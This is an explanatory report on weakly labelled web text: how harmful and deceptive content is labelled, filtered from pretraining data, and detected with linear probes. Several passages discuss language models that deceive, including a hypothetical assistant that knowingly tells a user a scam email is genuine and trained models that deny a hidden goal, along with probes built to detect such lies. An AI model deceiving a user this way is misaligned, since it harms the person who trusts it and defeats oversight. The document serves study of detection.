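# Weakly labelled internet text and how language models represent harmful and deceptive content

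## Weak labels, activations and probes

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It learns mostly from web text, some of which is hateful, fraudulent or false. Developers want to identify these documents so that they can remove them, mark them, or find out how the trained model represents them internally. No team can read the whole collection, so in *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used software to sort 600 billion tokens.

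A *weak label* comes from an automatic or indirect rule, without careful human judgement of each text. For example, a program might label every email that asks for a money transfer as "spam". The system that assigns the label, here the program, is the *labeller*. *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022) gives a similar example, in which one rule flags any email that contains a link or a money-transfer request and another clears any email from a known contact. It adds that such rules perform poorly alone. In *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision*, Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) list keyword rules, databases of known facts, classifiers built for related tasks, off-the-shelf tools and non-expert crowd workers among the usual sources of weak labels. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) adds large language models that label a text on instruction. All of these labellers make mistakes, and *label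 noise* is the disagreement between the weak label and the label a careful judge would give.

Developers usually build a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns vocabulary, facts and style by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on a much smaller, selected set, typically conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully and refuses dangerous requests. Maini and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on collections such as FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages chosen for educational value, and then fine-tuned them on chat dialogues mixed with safety examples. Unless someone adds labels, the pretraining objective doesn't distinguish a scam email from an article about scams, because both are text to predict.

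### One scam, three texts

Take an email that tells its recipient that a parcel is waiting at customs and asks for a small payment through a link. There is no parcel. A newspaper reports on the scam and prints the email in full. Some time later a writer publishes a short story whose narrator sends the same email to a few thousand strangers. A careful judge would label the three texts like this:

| Text | Harmful | About harm | Deceptive | About deception |
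|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam email | yes | no | yes | no |
| News report | no | yes | no | yes |
| Short story | no | yes | no | yes |

The email commits fraud, but it is ostensibly about a parcel. The report and the story are about fraud and contain the fraudulent sentences word for word, but neither defrauds anyone. The columns are not opposites, since a how-to guide for running the scam is both harmful and about harm. The guide is also about deception, but it does not deceive its reader, because it truthfully explains how to cheat other people.

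Philosophers of language call the underlying difference *use* and *mention*, and automatic systems have had trouble with it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected replies that repeat a hateful or false claim to rebut it. GPT-4, the best model in their comparison, classed 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation as uses of the claim. Newer models may well do better, but any labeller that relies mainly on the words themselves is prone to this mistake. For example, the money-transfer rule above would flag the news report as readily as the email.

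How a labeller should treat the report depends on how its designers define harmful, and definitions differ. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, sort web pages into Safe, Topical and Toxic. Guides to financial fraud are Toxic, while news reporting and security-awareness material are Topical and are kept. The scheme doesn't mention fiction about fraud, but it sorts by intent, so the story is presumably Topical too. Maini and colleagues instead score severity from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). A text scores 0 only if it makes no reference to illegal activity. Brief mentions of a crime raise the score to 3 and detailed references raise it to 4, so the report and the story both score fairly high. The rubric doesn't cover text that itself defrauds its reader, so a labeller that followed the wording closely could score the newspaper article above the scam. That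 would be consistent with the rubric, which is about suitability for general audiences and classrooms, but it would be a poor label for harm.

### Counting the mistakes

The *base rate* is the share of all texts that truly belong to a class. If 3 web pages in 100 are toxic, the base rate of toxic pages is 3%. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1–4.1% of pages in large web collections are toxic and another 3.4–10.6% are Topical, meaning they are about harm but not harmful themselves. Topical pages therefore outnumber toxic ones, and a labeller that confuses the two can mislabel many pages.

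*Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are truly positive. If a labeller flags ten emails as scams and eight are scams, its precision is 0.8. *Recall* is the share of truly positive texts that the labeller flags. If there were twenty scam emails in total, its recall is 0.4. Mendu and colleagues built a labeller by prompting GPT-4o. On 491 pages that two experts had labelled by hand, it reached a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 for toxic pages.

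A labeller's precision depends on the base rate, so a figure measured on one dataset does not apply to another with a different base rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a labeller catches 80% of toxic pages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On a balanced test of 1,000 pages, it flags 400 toxic pages and 25 harmless ones, for a precision of 94%. On 1,000 ordinary web pages with a base rate of 3%, the same labeller flags 24 toxic pages and about 48 harmless ones, for a precision of 33%.

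Many labellers give a score instead of a yes or no, and items that score above a chosen threshold are flagged. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. With an AUROC of 0.9, a random scam email outscores a random ordinary email nine times in ten; 0.5 is chance. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect in practice.

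### Inside the model

A language model turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and each layer in turn adds its own output to that vector. The *activation* *h* at a given layer and token is the value of this vector there. One example is the vector at the model's 22nd layer for the word "customs" in the scam email.

A *direction* is a vector in the same space along which some concept varies. If moving along a vector takes activations from typical harmless text towards typical fraudulent text, that vector is a candidate "fraud" direction. Projecting an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. This is done by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A single activation has sizeable projections on many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the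 example of an input that scores high on "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps on "Matterhorn" too. The scam email might score high on "payment", "urgency" and "parcel", and perhaps on "fraud".

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations over texts labelled harmful, average them over texts labelled harmless, and subtract one mean from the other. This requires only labelled text. *Steering* means adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the activations, or removing the vector from them, while the model generates text. If steering changes the output as expected, that is evidence that the direction influences what the model does.

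The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They count the many successes of probing and steering as evidence for it, but there are documented cases in which a model represents something along a curve or spreads it over several interacting subspaces. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that a claim about a linear direction is well defined only relative to a particular model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. For harm, the weak label supplies the definition, so two teams that each report a "harm direction" may have found different things if one used labels from the 0-to-5 rubric and the other used the Safe, Topical and Toxic scheme.

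A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. In the usual form it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where *w* is a direction, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a probe could take the activation at the last token of an email and return 0.93 for "scam". Training adjusts only *w* and *b*; the language model itself stays fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early account of the method, is modest about what such a classifier measures: how well a flat boundary separates the classes at that layer. Barez and colleagues add that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations and leaves open whether the model uses it. There is a further catch when the labelled texts differ in more than one respect. If every positive example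 is an email and every negative example is a newspaper article, a probe can score perfectly by picking up the difference between emails and articles.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe at layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and averaged its scores over all the tokens in each reply. Across their test sets, the probe separated deceptive from honest replies with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. When they set the threshold at the score that only 1% of ordinary chat replies exceeded, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. A probe built the same way at layer 24 still had a fairly good AUROC, but its recall at the 1% threshold fell to nearly zero on two of the test sets.

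### What people do with a weak label

Weak labels are most often used to choose or mark training text. Maini and colleagues had a GPT-4-class model score a sample of web pages, then trained a small classifier on those scores. They scored the corpus with both this classifier and a second, prompted model, and kept the higher score for each page because they would rather lose some harmless text than let harmful text through. They used these scores to decide which pages went into training unchanged and which ones another model rewrote. In some training runs, they also put the label in the text itself by inserting a special warning token at 5% of positions throughout harmful documents.

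A weak label can also affect how training updates the model's weights without being part of the text the model reads. For instance, an extra term in the training objective can push one chosen part of the activation up on text labelled harmful and down on all other text. Another option is to let labelled text update only a chosen subset of the weights. Both methods are meant to influence where in the network a concept is represented.

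Finally, researchers can use weak labels to train or test a probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did both. They took the training labels from the instructions in the prompts and most of the test labels from GPT-4o, which graded each reply as honest, deceptive or ambiguous. The AUROCs above therefore measure agreement with GPT-4o's grades, which the researchers spot-checked.

The damage a wrong label does depends on how the label is used. Suppose a labeller marks the news report about the parcel scam as harmful. If developers use the label to filter training data, the model loses an article that explains how the fraud works. If they use it as a signal inside the network, the model represents the topic of crime in the place they had reserved for harm. If they use it as a probe target, the probe learns to respond to crime reporting, and if the test labels come from the same labeller, the test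 will count that response as a success.

### Three things called "deceptive"

The table above separates two meanings of the word. The report and the story are *about* deception, while the email *deceives its reader*. A model can read all three, or predict every word of them in pretraining, without deceiving anybody. The remaining meaning is that the *model itself is deceiving* someone, and a label on a web page does not describe the model's conduct.

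Suppose the recipient of the email pastes it into a chat assistant and asks whether it is genuine. If the assistant takes the email at face value and says yes, it has made an error, though one that may cost the person money. If it has just looked up the sender, found a fraud warning, and still says yes, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *knowing falsehood*, a statement that the model believes to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves the narrower term *strategic deception* for a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. The assistant would meet that description if it said yes so that the person would pay. An assistant that writes the scam email at a user's request has produced a deceptive text without deceiving the user. If the user asks it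 to play a con artist, Smith and colleagues think it unclear whether its lies count as the model's own.

Anyone who reads the transcript in the fraud warning case can see the lie, but other lies can't be identified from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two specially trained models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one of them has the goal, so only its denials are lies, and a labeller that reads only the text cannot correctly label identical denials from both models.

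Ordinary web text cannot supply the labels needed to train a probe for this last meaning, so researchers use indirect substitutes. The main training set in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work consists of pairs of prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one, but the reply to both is the same true sentence, such as the statement that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains probes for Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model from Google, on pairs of the same design. The replies are *off-policy* text, meaning that the probed model reads them but did not write them. Half of them are labelled "deceptive", although all are true and nobody has deceived anyone. Researchers hope that the instruction alone makes the model represent an intention to deceive.

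The AUROCs suggest that the probe works to some extent. But it also gave high scores to honest replies in scenarios where lying would have been advantageous, and to characters' honest confessions of past misconduct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that it responds partly to whether the situation is related to deception at all, as it is in both the news report and the short story.

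## How harmful web text is labelled automatically

### Lists and comment classifiers

Word lists are the oldest way to label web text. A program flags every page that contains a listed word, and developers delete the flagged pages. Mendu and colleagues link the keyword filters of C4 and FineWeb, two widely used training collections, to the same public list of obscene words. With a list of blocked sites, the program removes every page from a listed domain without checking the text. Lists take very little computation to apply, and anyone can read one and see why a page was removed.

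Word lists ignore context, so a filter may flag a medical article on suicide prevention because it contains the term "self-harm". Maini and colleagues still use phrase lists to estimate how much harmful content a corpus contains. Their self-harm list includes "suicide hotline", and their defamation list includes "defamation lawsuit". Lists also miss harm expressed in ordinary words. A list of obscenities would catch nothing in the parcel scam email. A profanity checker of the kind used to filter the Pile, an older training collection, caught only 3% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher for harm.

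Lists seem to work better on harmful content that can be recognised by its vocabulary. Mendu and colleagues found that toxic sexual pages make up 2.2% of Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered archive of the web, but only 0.5% of C4 and 0.9% of FineWeb. Toxic pages about hate and violence make up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of both C4 and FineWeb. The collections also differ in their quality filters, so the comparison is only suggestive.

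Classifiers trained on online comments were the next step. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, published a large set of comments that people had rated for toxicity, and offered the Perspective API, which returns a toxicity score for a submitted text. These classifiers consider more than single words, but they are meant for short comments and a narrow range of harms. To apply Perspective to web pages, Mendu and colleagues cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and kept the highest score. Perspective found about half of the pages that their experts had labelled toxic. A classifier for rude comments is unlikely to catch a politely written guide to running a scam.

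### Why there are two models

In the current design, developers write a rubric and prompt a large model, the *teacher*, to apply it to a sample of pages. They train a small classifier, the *student*, to reproduce the teacher's labels. Then they choose a threshold and run the student over the whole corpus.

Developers use a student model because labelling the whole corpus with the teacher would take too much compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering dangerous biology out of training data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) estimate that a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. By that rule, a 70-billion-parameter teacher would need 7 × 10²² operations to process their 500 billion tokens of pretraining text once. Training their 6.9-billion-parameter language model took 3.14 × 10²², less than half as many. The student that Maini and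 colleagues used has 137 million parameters, so it would need about a five-hundredth of the teacher's operations to process the same text. However, its labels only imitate the teacher's judgement, which it learned from a tiny part of the corpus.

### The rubric

The rubric in Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* runs from 0 to 5. In shortened form:

| Score | Name | What puts a text at this level |
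|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | No profanity, adult themes, violence or references to illegal activity |
| 1 | Minimally unsafe | Mild profanity, references to alcohol, mild romance |
| 2 | Slightly unsafe | Minor insults; mild financial, legal or medical advice without a disclaimer; passing mentions of politics or religion |
| 3 | Moderately unsafe | Stereotypes, adult themes, moderate violence; brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime |
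| 4 | Clearly unsafe | Slurs, extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to illegal activity, encouragement of self-harm or violence |
| 5 | Highly unsafe | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts, private personal data |

The labeller gives the text the highest score that any part of it earns, instead of adding points. In the rubric's worked example, a sentence that calls for the overthrow of a corrupt government gets a 4, with "illegal activity" as the reason.

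A single scale is easy to use, since a developer can keep everything below some number. But it gives very different things the same score. An amateur's tax tip, a mild insult and a passing mention of religion all score 2, so the score can't be used to remove the tax tips and keep the mentions of religion. The teacher also returns a short reason, which would help here, but the student is trained only on the number. Under the highest-score rule, one quoted slur can also set the score of a long history article.

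### The teacher

Maini and colleagues drew their sample from the part of FineWeb that had already been used to train a classifier of educational value. They give conflicting accounts of who labelled it. In the abstract, they credit GPT-4 with labelling 10,000 examples. In the methods section, they attribute the scoring to GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and call the 10,000 examples "expert-annotated". A few lines later, they name GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-4, as the model that assigned the scores. GPT-4o-mini is the most likely candidate, since most of the more detailed passages name it.

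Who labelled the training pages affects how to interpret the test results, because GPT-4o-mini labelled the held-out pages used to compare the classifiers. If it also labelled the training pages, a classifier that copied its mistakes would be marked correct for them. If experts labelled the training pages, a classifier that followed the experts would be marked wrong wherever they disagreed with GPT-4o-mini.

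The researchers had the teacher give a reason with each score, which they believe improves the scores. But their prompt's reply format puts the score before the reason, and a language model writes from left to right, so the reason can't affect the score. Reasoning could help only if the model did it before filling in the format, and the smaller models had no chance to. About a quarter of the LLaMA models' replies broke the required format, so the researchers started each reply with the format already in place. The LLaMA models then gave many harmless pages a 4 or 5. The researchers chose Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, as the prompted model to score the corpus alongside the student.

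Automatic labels depend on the model that applies the rubric as well as on the rubric itself. Mendu and colleagues refined the prompt for their GPT-4o labeller over several rounds. The prompt, called TTP (Topical and Toxic Prompt), includes worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. With this prompt, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages, Gemini 2 Flash found 55%, Gemma 2 27B found 23% and a model based on DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. A "toxic" label from this system therefore means that GPT-4o classified the page as toxic when given this prompt.

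### Training the student

FineWeb's makers had already removed some of the worst pages, so a random sample contains few severe examples. Maini and colleagues added some from elsewhere. They list this training mixture:

| Source | Examples | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 30,000 | Mostly safe web pages |
| 4chan, an anonymous message board | 3,000 | 125 posts from each of 24 categories of unsafe content |
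| ToxiGen | 3,000 | Machine-generated hate speech, much of it implicit |
| Jigsaw | 3,000 | Comments that raters marked as toxic |

The total is 39,000, nearly four times the 10,000 examples given in the abstract, and the paper does not explain the difference. Its description of the mixture also does not explain how comments labelled only "toxic" received a score between 0 and 5.

The added sources give the student enough severe examples to learn from, but they differ from the safe pages in type of text as well as in harm. Most of the safe examples are web pages, while the 9,000 added examples are message-board posts, comments and machine-written statements. A student can do well on this mixture partly by recognising the style of a comment. It may then score a harmless forum thread too high and a well-edited extremist essay too low. The probe that learned to tell emails from newspaper articles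 had the same problem.

The student is an embedding model, a small network that turns a passage into a vector, with a linear layer on top that predicts one of the six scores. The researchers treated the scores as six separate classes because this worked better than predicting a number and rounding it. But the standard training objective for separate classes ignores their order, so when the right score is 5, it penalizes the student no more for putting most of the probability on 0 than for putting it on 4.

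Safe pages still dominate the mixture, and a student could score well by calling almost everything safe. To prevent this, the researchers gave unsafe examples extra weight in the training loss:

L = − Σ wᵢ log pᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the probability that the student assigns to the correct score of example *i*. The weight *wᵢ* is 1 for an example with score 0 and λ for any other example. For the larger embedding models, λ is 100.

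A simplified case with two classes, safe and unsafe, shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that a share *q* of the pages of some kind are unsafe, that the student cannot tell them from the safe ones, and that the loss weights unsafe pages λ times as heavily as safe ones. The student minimises the loss by giving each such page a probability of λ*q* / (λ*q* + 1 − *q*) of being unsafe. This exceeds one half when *q* exceeds 1/(1 + λ), which is about 1% for λ = 100. The student would then flag every page of that kind, even if 98 or 99 in 100 were harmless. The researchers accepted lower overall accuracy to miss fewer unsafe pages.

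The student can take in only 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page of print, so Maini and colleagues split longer texts into chunks, scored each chunk and used the highest score for the whole document. A dangerous paragraph deep inside a long document can therefore still get the whole document flagged, but every extra chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. If the student wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, independently of one another, it would flag 18% of harmless documents that are 20 chunks long.

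Chunking also removes context. If the newspaper report on the parcel scam prints the email in full, one chunk may contain only the email. The student then scores that chunk as it would score the scam itself, and the whole report receives that score. When Mendu and colleagues doubled their student's input from 512 to 1,024 tokens, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose slightly, from 0.83 to 0.85.

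### Combining scores and choosing a threshold

Maini and colleagues kept the higher of the student's score and Qwen's, so they missed an unsafe page only when both models missed it. Of the held-out pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, the student found 77%, Qwen found 89%, and the two together found 95%. If their mistakes had been independent, the two together would have missed about 2% of these pages. They missed nearly 5%, so they tend to miss the same pages.

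However, a false alarm from either model is enough to raise a page's score. The F1 score averaged over the six levels was 0.41 for the student alone and 0.36 for the combination, and much of the drop comes from pages that should have scored 0. The researchers had another model rewrite pages with scores from 1 to 3 in an educational style, and turned those with a 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. A harmless page with too high a score is therefore rewritten needlessly, but most of its information may survive, whereas deleting every page that scored above 0 would have removed all of it.

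*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) applied the classifier from *Safety Pretraining* to 500 billion tokens of Dolma 3, another large training collection, and treated every document with a score of 3 or more as harmful. These documents contained 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the text. Under the rubric, a brief mention of a crime is enough for a 3, so the text labelled harmful probably includes a good deal of ordinary news.

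It probably also misses a lot. The classifier that Maini and colleagues released is a larger student model than the one in their pipeline, and it comes without Qwen's second score. In their tests, it found 89% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, but only 66% of those scored 3 or higher. The extra weight in training explains part of the difference, because it rewards the student for separating 0 from higher scores but not for separating 2 from 3. If Minder and colleagues used the released classifier on its own, they used it at a cutoff where it misses a larger share of pages.

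### HarmFormer and the topical page

HarmFormer, the student model that Mendu and colleagues built, has five outputs, one for each kind of harm. Each output classifies the page as Safe, Topical or Toxic, without grading severity. The table gives examples of the distinction between these labels and shows how well HarmFormer identified toxic pages for each kind of harm.

| Harm | Topical | Toxic | Precision | Recall |
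|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | History of riots and protests | Promotion of racial hatred | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Ideological harm | Reporting on conspiracy theories | Health disinformation | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | Sexual health resources | Sexual exploitation material | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | Cybersecurity advice | Guides to financial fraud | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted harm | Recovery programmes | Romanticised suicide | 0.88 | 0.88 |

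For toxic pages of any kind, precision was 0.88 and recall 0.81.

Separate outputs let a developer apply different rules to different harms, such as strict filtering for sexual exploitation material and more lenient filtering for politics. The Topical class is meant to keep pages such as the news report on the parcel scam from being removed. But it requires the labeller to identify a page's purpose, which is harder than identifying its subject. HarmFormer does worst on hate and violence, where a toxic page and a report about it may contain the same sentences. Most of its false alarms were pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them. The teacher makes the same mistake, so HarmFormer probably learned some of these errors from its training labels.

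To build the training set, the researchers had GPT-4o apply TTP to 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They selected 258,000 of these, leaving out most of the safe ones so that the student would be trained on enough examples of the rarer classes. They report using 253,000 pages for training and 14,000 each for development and testing, which adds up to 281,000 rather than 258,000, so at least one figure must be wrong.

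The precision in the table would be lower on the web, because the test pages come from the same selection, in which safe pages are scarce, and precision falls as harmful pages become rarer. The table also treats GPT-4o's labels as the correct answers, so it measures how closely HarmFormer matches its teacher. An OpenAI test set of 1,680 short texts gives a more independent comparison. On that set, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.91, while HarmFormer, with only 149 million parameters, had 0.64 and 0.84.

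### Filters for dangerous knowledge

Some developers want to remove technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Intent matters much less for this purpose, because readers can learn a dangerous laboratory procedure as well from an article that reproduces it as from the original, whatever the article's author thinks of it. The labeller therefore only needs to recognise the subject matter. Word lists are useful again here because technical subjects have distinctive vocabularies.

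O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep language models from learning biology that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in biological attacks. They started with an existing collection that experts had divided into 24,453 sensitive papers on these subjects and 66,360 papers on general biology. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the sensitive papers, then checked each term for relevance. The researchers also required at least 40% of a term's occurrences to be in the sensitive papers, which left 6,178 terms. Some of these, such as "interferon response" and "in situ hybridisation", are still ordinary biology terms.

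A document with fewer than two of these terms goes into the training set without further checks. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass at this stage. The rest can go to a classifier based on ModernBERT, a small text model that processes up to 8,192 tokens at once. Because the classifier doesn't run on most of the corpus, the full two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation required for training.

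The word list alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% on the researchers' test set. The web pages in that set all come from pages the list had already flagged, so the recall figure doesn't account for sensitive web pages that the list misses. More than a third of the test documents are sensitive, which makes the precision higher than it would be in use. A better estimate of precision comes from roughly 75,000 flagged web pages that the large Llama model labelled for the classifier's training and testing. It labelled only about 11% of them as sensitive. At that rate, a developer who deletes everything the list flags removes about eight harmless pages for each sensitive one.

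The classifier is meant to keep those harmless documents from being discarded. Nearly all the expert labels in its training data were on scientific papers, so a classifier trained on them might fail to recognise the same knowledge in a lecture or an exam. This is similar to the problem with 4chan posts and Jigsaw comments. O'Brien and colleagues had a smaller Llama model rewrite every sensitive paper, and a sample of the general ones, as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They also added the Llama-labelled web pages, bringing the training set to 198,184 documents. The rewrites make it harder for the classifier to rely on the style of a scientific paper, although text written by a model also has its own style.

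They then chose a very low threshold, removing a document if the classifier gave any part of it at least a 0.0105 probability of being sensitive. This is close to the odds implied by a weight of 100 in the training loss, but a developer can change the threshold without retraining the classifier. The effect is clearest in the last phase of training, when the model reads a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents. The word list alone removed 9.4% of them, while the two-stage filter removed 5.0% at the low threshold and 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5.

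The additional deletions brought little benefit. On two tests of the sensitive knowledge, an unfiltered model averaged 39.7% correct, a model filtered with the word list alone 29.9%, and a model filtered with both stages throughout 30.5%. On general-knowledge tests, the model filtered with both stages did slightly better than the one filtered with the list alone.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this kind of filtering works better for knowledge than for toxicity. Exact facts come from a small number of documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents has few other ways to learn the facts. Rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact. If they are right, there is good reason to accept false alarms for the sake of recall when filtering knowledge, but less reason to do so when filtering toxic text.

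All the filters described so far give each document a single label. *Deep Ignorance* removes a long article, including its harmless parts, if any one part exceeds the threshold. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) instead filters individual tokens. In principle, this could remove a dangerous passage and keep the text around it, but the labeller must decide where the passage begins and ends, which a document-level label does not show.

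AI companies have published less about their filters. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Anthropic. They used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the remaining text. The models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by a third, and the researchers report that the models kept their useful capabilities. Blockchain News' *Anthropic Uses Claude 3 Sonnet Small Model to Efficiently Detect and Remove* (2025), a second-hand account of a social media post by the company, reports that Anthropic compared six classifiers and found one based on a small model from the Claude 3 Sonnet series the most effective and efficient. It gives no error rates.

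OpenAI has also filtered pretraining data to remove hazardous biological knowledge, according to documentation for its 2025 open-weight model quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). In the same article, Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, calls the large companies "incredibly secretive" about how they prepare their training data.

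## Where labels for deception come from

A careful reader with a clear rubric can usually decide from a text alone whether it encourages suicide or explains how to commit fraud. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the writer believed and wanted, which the text may not show. Suppose two customers review the same phone and both write, "The battery lasts all day." One tested the battery and believes this, but the other saw the phone go flat by noon and lied because the seller paid for the review.

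Human judges who rely on intuition typically detect deception only slightly better than chance, according to *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore take most deception labels from something outside the text, such as the website's reputation or the instructions the writer received.

### False statements, lies and deception

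A *false statement* is one that does not match the facts, whatever the speaker thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a *lie* as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. A lie can therefore turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies to his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing the man is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery.

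*Deception*, in the traditional sense, means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A person can deceive without making a false statement, or any statement, for example by fooling a thief by packing a bag as though leaving on holiday. The attempt must succeed, so a scam email that nobody believes is a lie but not deception. Datasets usually label the attempt, because they seldom record what the reader came to believe.

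Four cases show how far the three ideas come apart:

| Case | False statement | Lie | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake: a newspaper prints a wrong figure that it believes to be right | yes | no | no |
| Misleading truth: a woman saw her ex-boyfriend last night; when her partner asks about him, she says only that he has been ill, which is true | no | no | yes, if it works |
| Fiction: a novelist describes a murder that never happened | yes | no | no |
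| Satire: a comic website reports that the government has banned Mondays | yes | no | no |

A labeller that checked only whether each sentence was true would label the mistake, the novel and the satire as deceptive, and miss the one case of deception.

Philosophers dispute some of these answers. Some hold that a person can deceive by mistake, and others count a misleading truth as a lie. The answers for fiction and satire depend on the author's intention. A novelist who wants readers to take the book for a true story in disguise is lying under the traditional definition. A reader who mistakes a satirical article for news forms a false belief that the author did not intend.

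Philosophers also disagree about whether a lie requires an intention to deceive. A guilty witness who faces overwhelming evidence may say "I did not do it" without intending anyone to believe him. Don Fallis counts this as a lie because the witness asserts something he believes to be false. Research on language models has partly adopted this view. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of one large test set follow Fallis and define an AI's lie as a statement the AI believes to be false. With this definition, researchers don't have to establish what the model intended, but they still have to find out what it believes.

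### The reputation of the source

The method that takes the least work is to judge each publisher once and apply that label to everything it publishes. In *Weakly Supervised Learning for Fake News Detection on Twitter*, Helmstetter and Paulheim took 65 fake news sources and 46 trustworthy ones from existing lists, then labelled every tweet by its source. These 111 judgements gave them 401,414 labelled tweets, most of them from 2017.

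They read a sample of the tweets labelled "fake" and found that 15% were fake news, 40% were real news, and the rest were not news or were impossible to classify. Untrustworthy sources publish a lot of ordinary news. Some of the lists also seem to have included parody accounts and satire sites, so the "fake" class probably contains satire too. The label records that a tweet came from a listed source, which is only loosely related to whether the tweet is false.

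A classifier trained on these labels nevertheless worked fairly well. The researchers had expected some of the labelling errors to cancel out, because real news from an untrustworthy source also tends to appear in the much larger trustworthy class. They tested the classifier on 116 tweets that professional fact-checkers had judged fake and 116 similar tweets from trustworthy sources. Its F1 score was 0.77 when it used only the tweet and 0.90 when it also used information about the account. The second score may be too high, because the genuine test tweets came from sources that were also in the training data and the classifier may have recognised some of the accounts.

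The NELA-GT datasets apply the same method to news articles. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019) contains 713,534 articles from 194 outlets, with outlet ratings from eight assessment sites. It uses ratings of outlets instead of articles because fact-checkers concentrate on articles that attract a lot of attention, so a dataset of checked articles leaves out much of the misinformation that few people read. But outlet ratings depend on the organisations that supply them. *NELA-GT-2019* (2020) dropped NewsGuard's ratings after NewsGuard put them behind a paywall.

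*NELA-GT-2022* (Gruppi, Horne and Adali, 2022) contains 1,778,361 articles from 361 outlets. By this release, all the labels came from a single site, Media Bias/Fact Check, which scores each outlet's factuality from 0 to 5. The researchers group the scores into reliable, mixed and unreliable. Each article takes its outlet's label, so a correct football result on an unreliable site counts as unreliable. The text is also less suitable for training a language model because, for copyright reasons, the researchers replaced seven tokens in every hundred with "@" in all but the shortest articles.

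Labels can come from forums as well as outlets. For *r/Fakeddit*, Nakamura, Levy and Wang (2019) collected over a million posts from Reddit, a site made up of themed forums, and labelled each post according to its forum, using sets of two, three or six categories. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) still uses the dataset as a benchmark. A forum's theme can be better evidence of intention than an outlet's reputation. If a forum exists for satire, its members presumably post there to be funny, so a labeller can separate their posts from fake news. This method will still mislabel a genuine news story posted there.

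### Fact-checkers and readers

Fact-checkers judge individual claims. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017) introduced the LIAR dataset, which contains about 12,800 short statements, mostly about politics. Editors at PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rated each statement on a six-level scale from "true" to "pants on fire". The "pants on fire" level has 1,050 statements, and each of the others has between 2,063 and 2,638.

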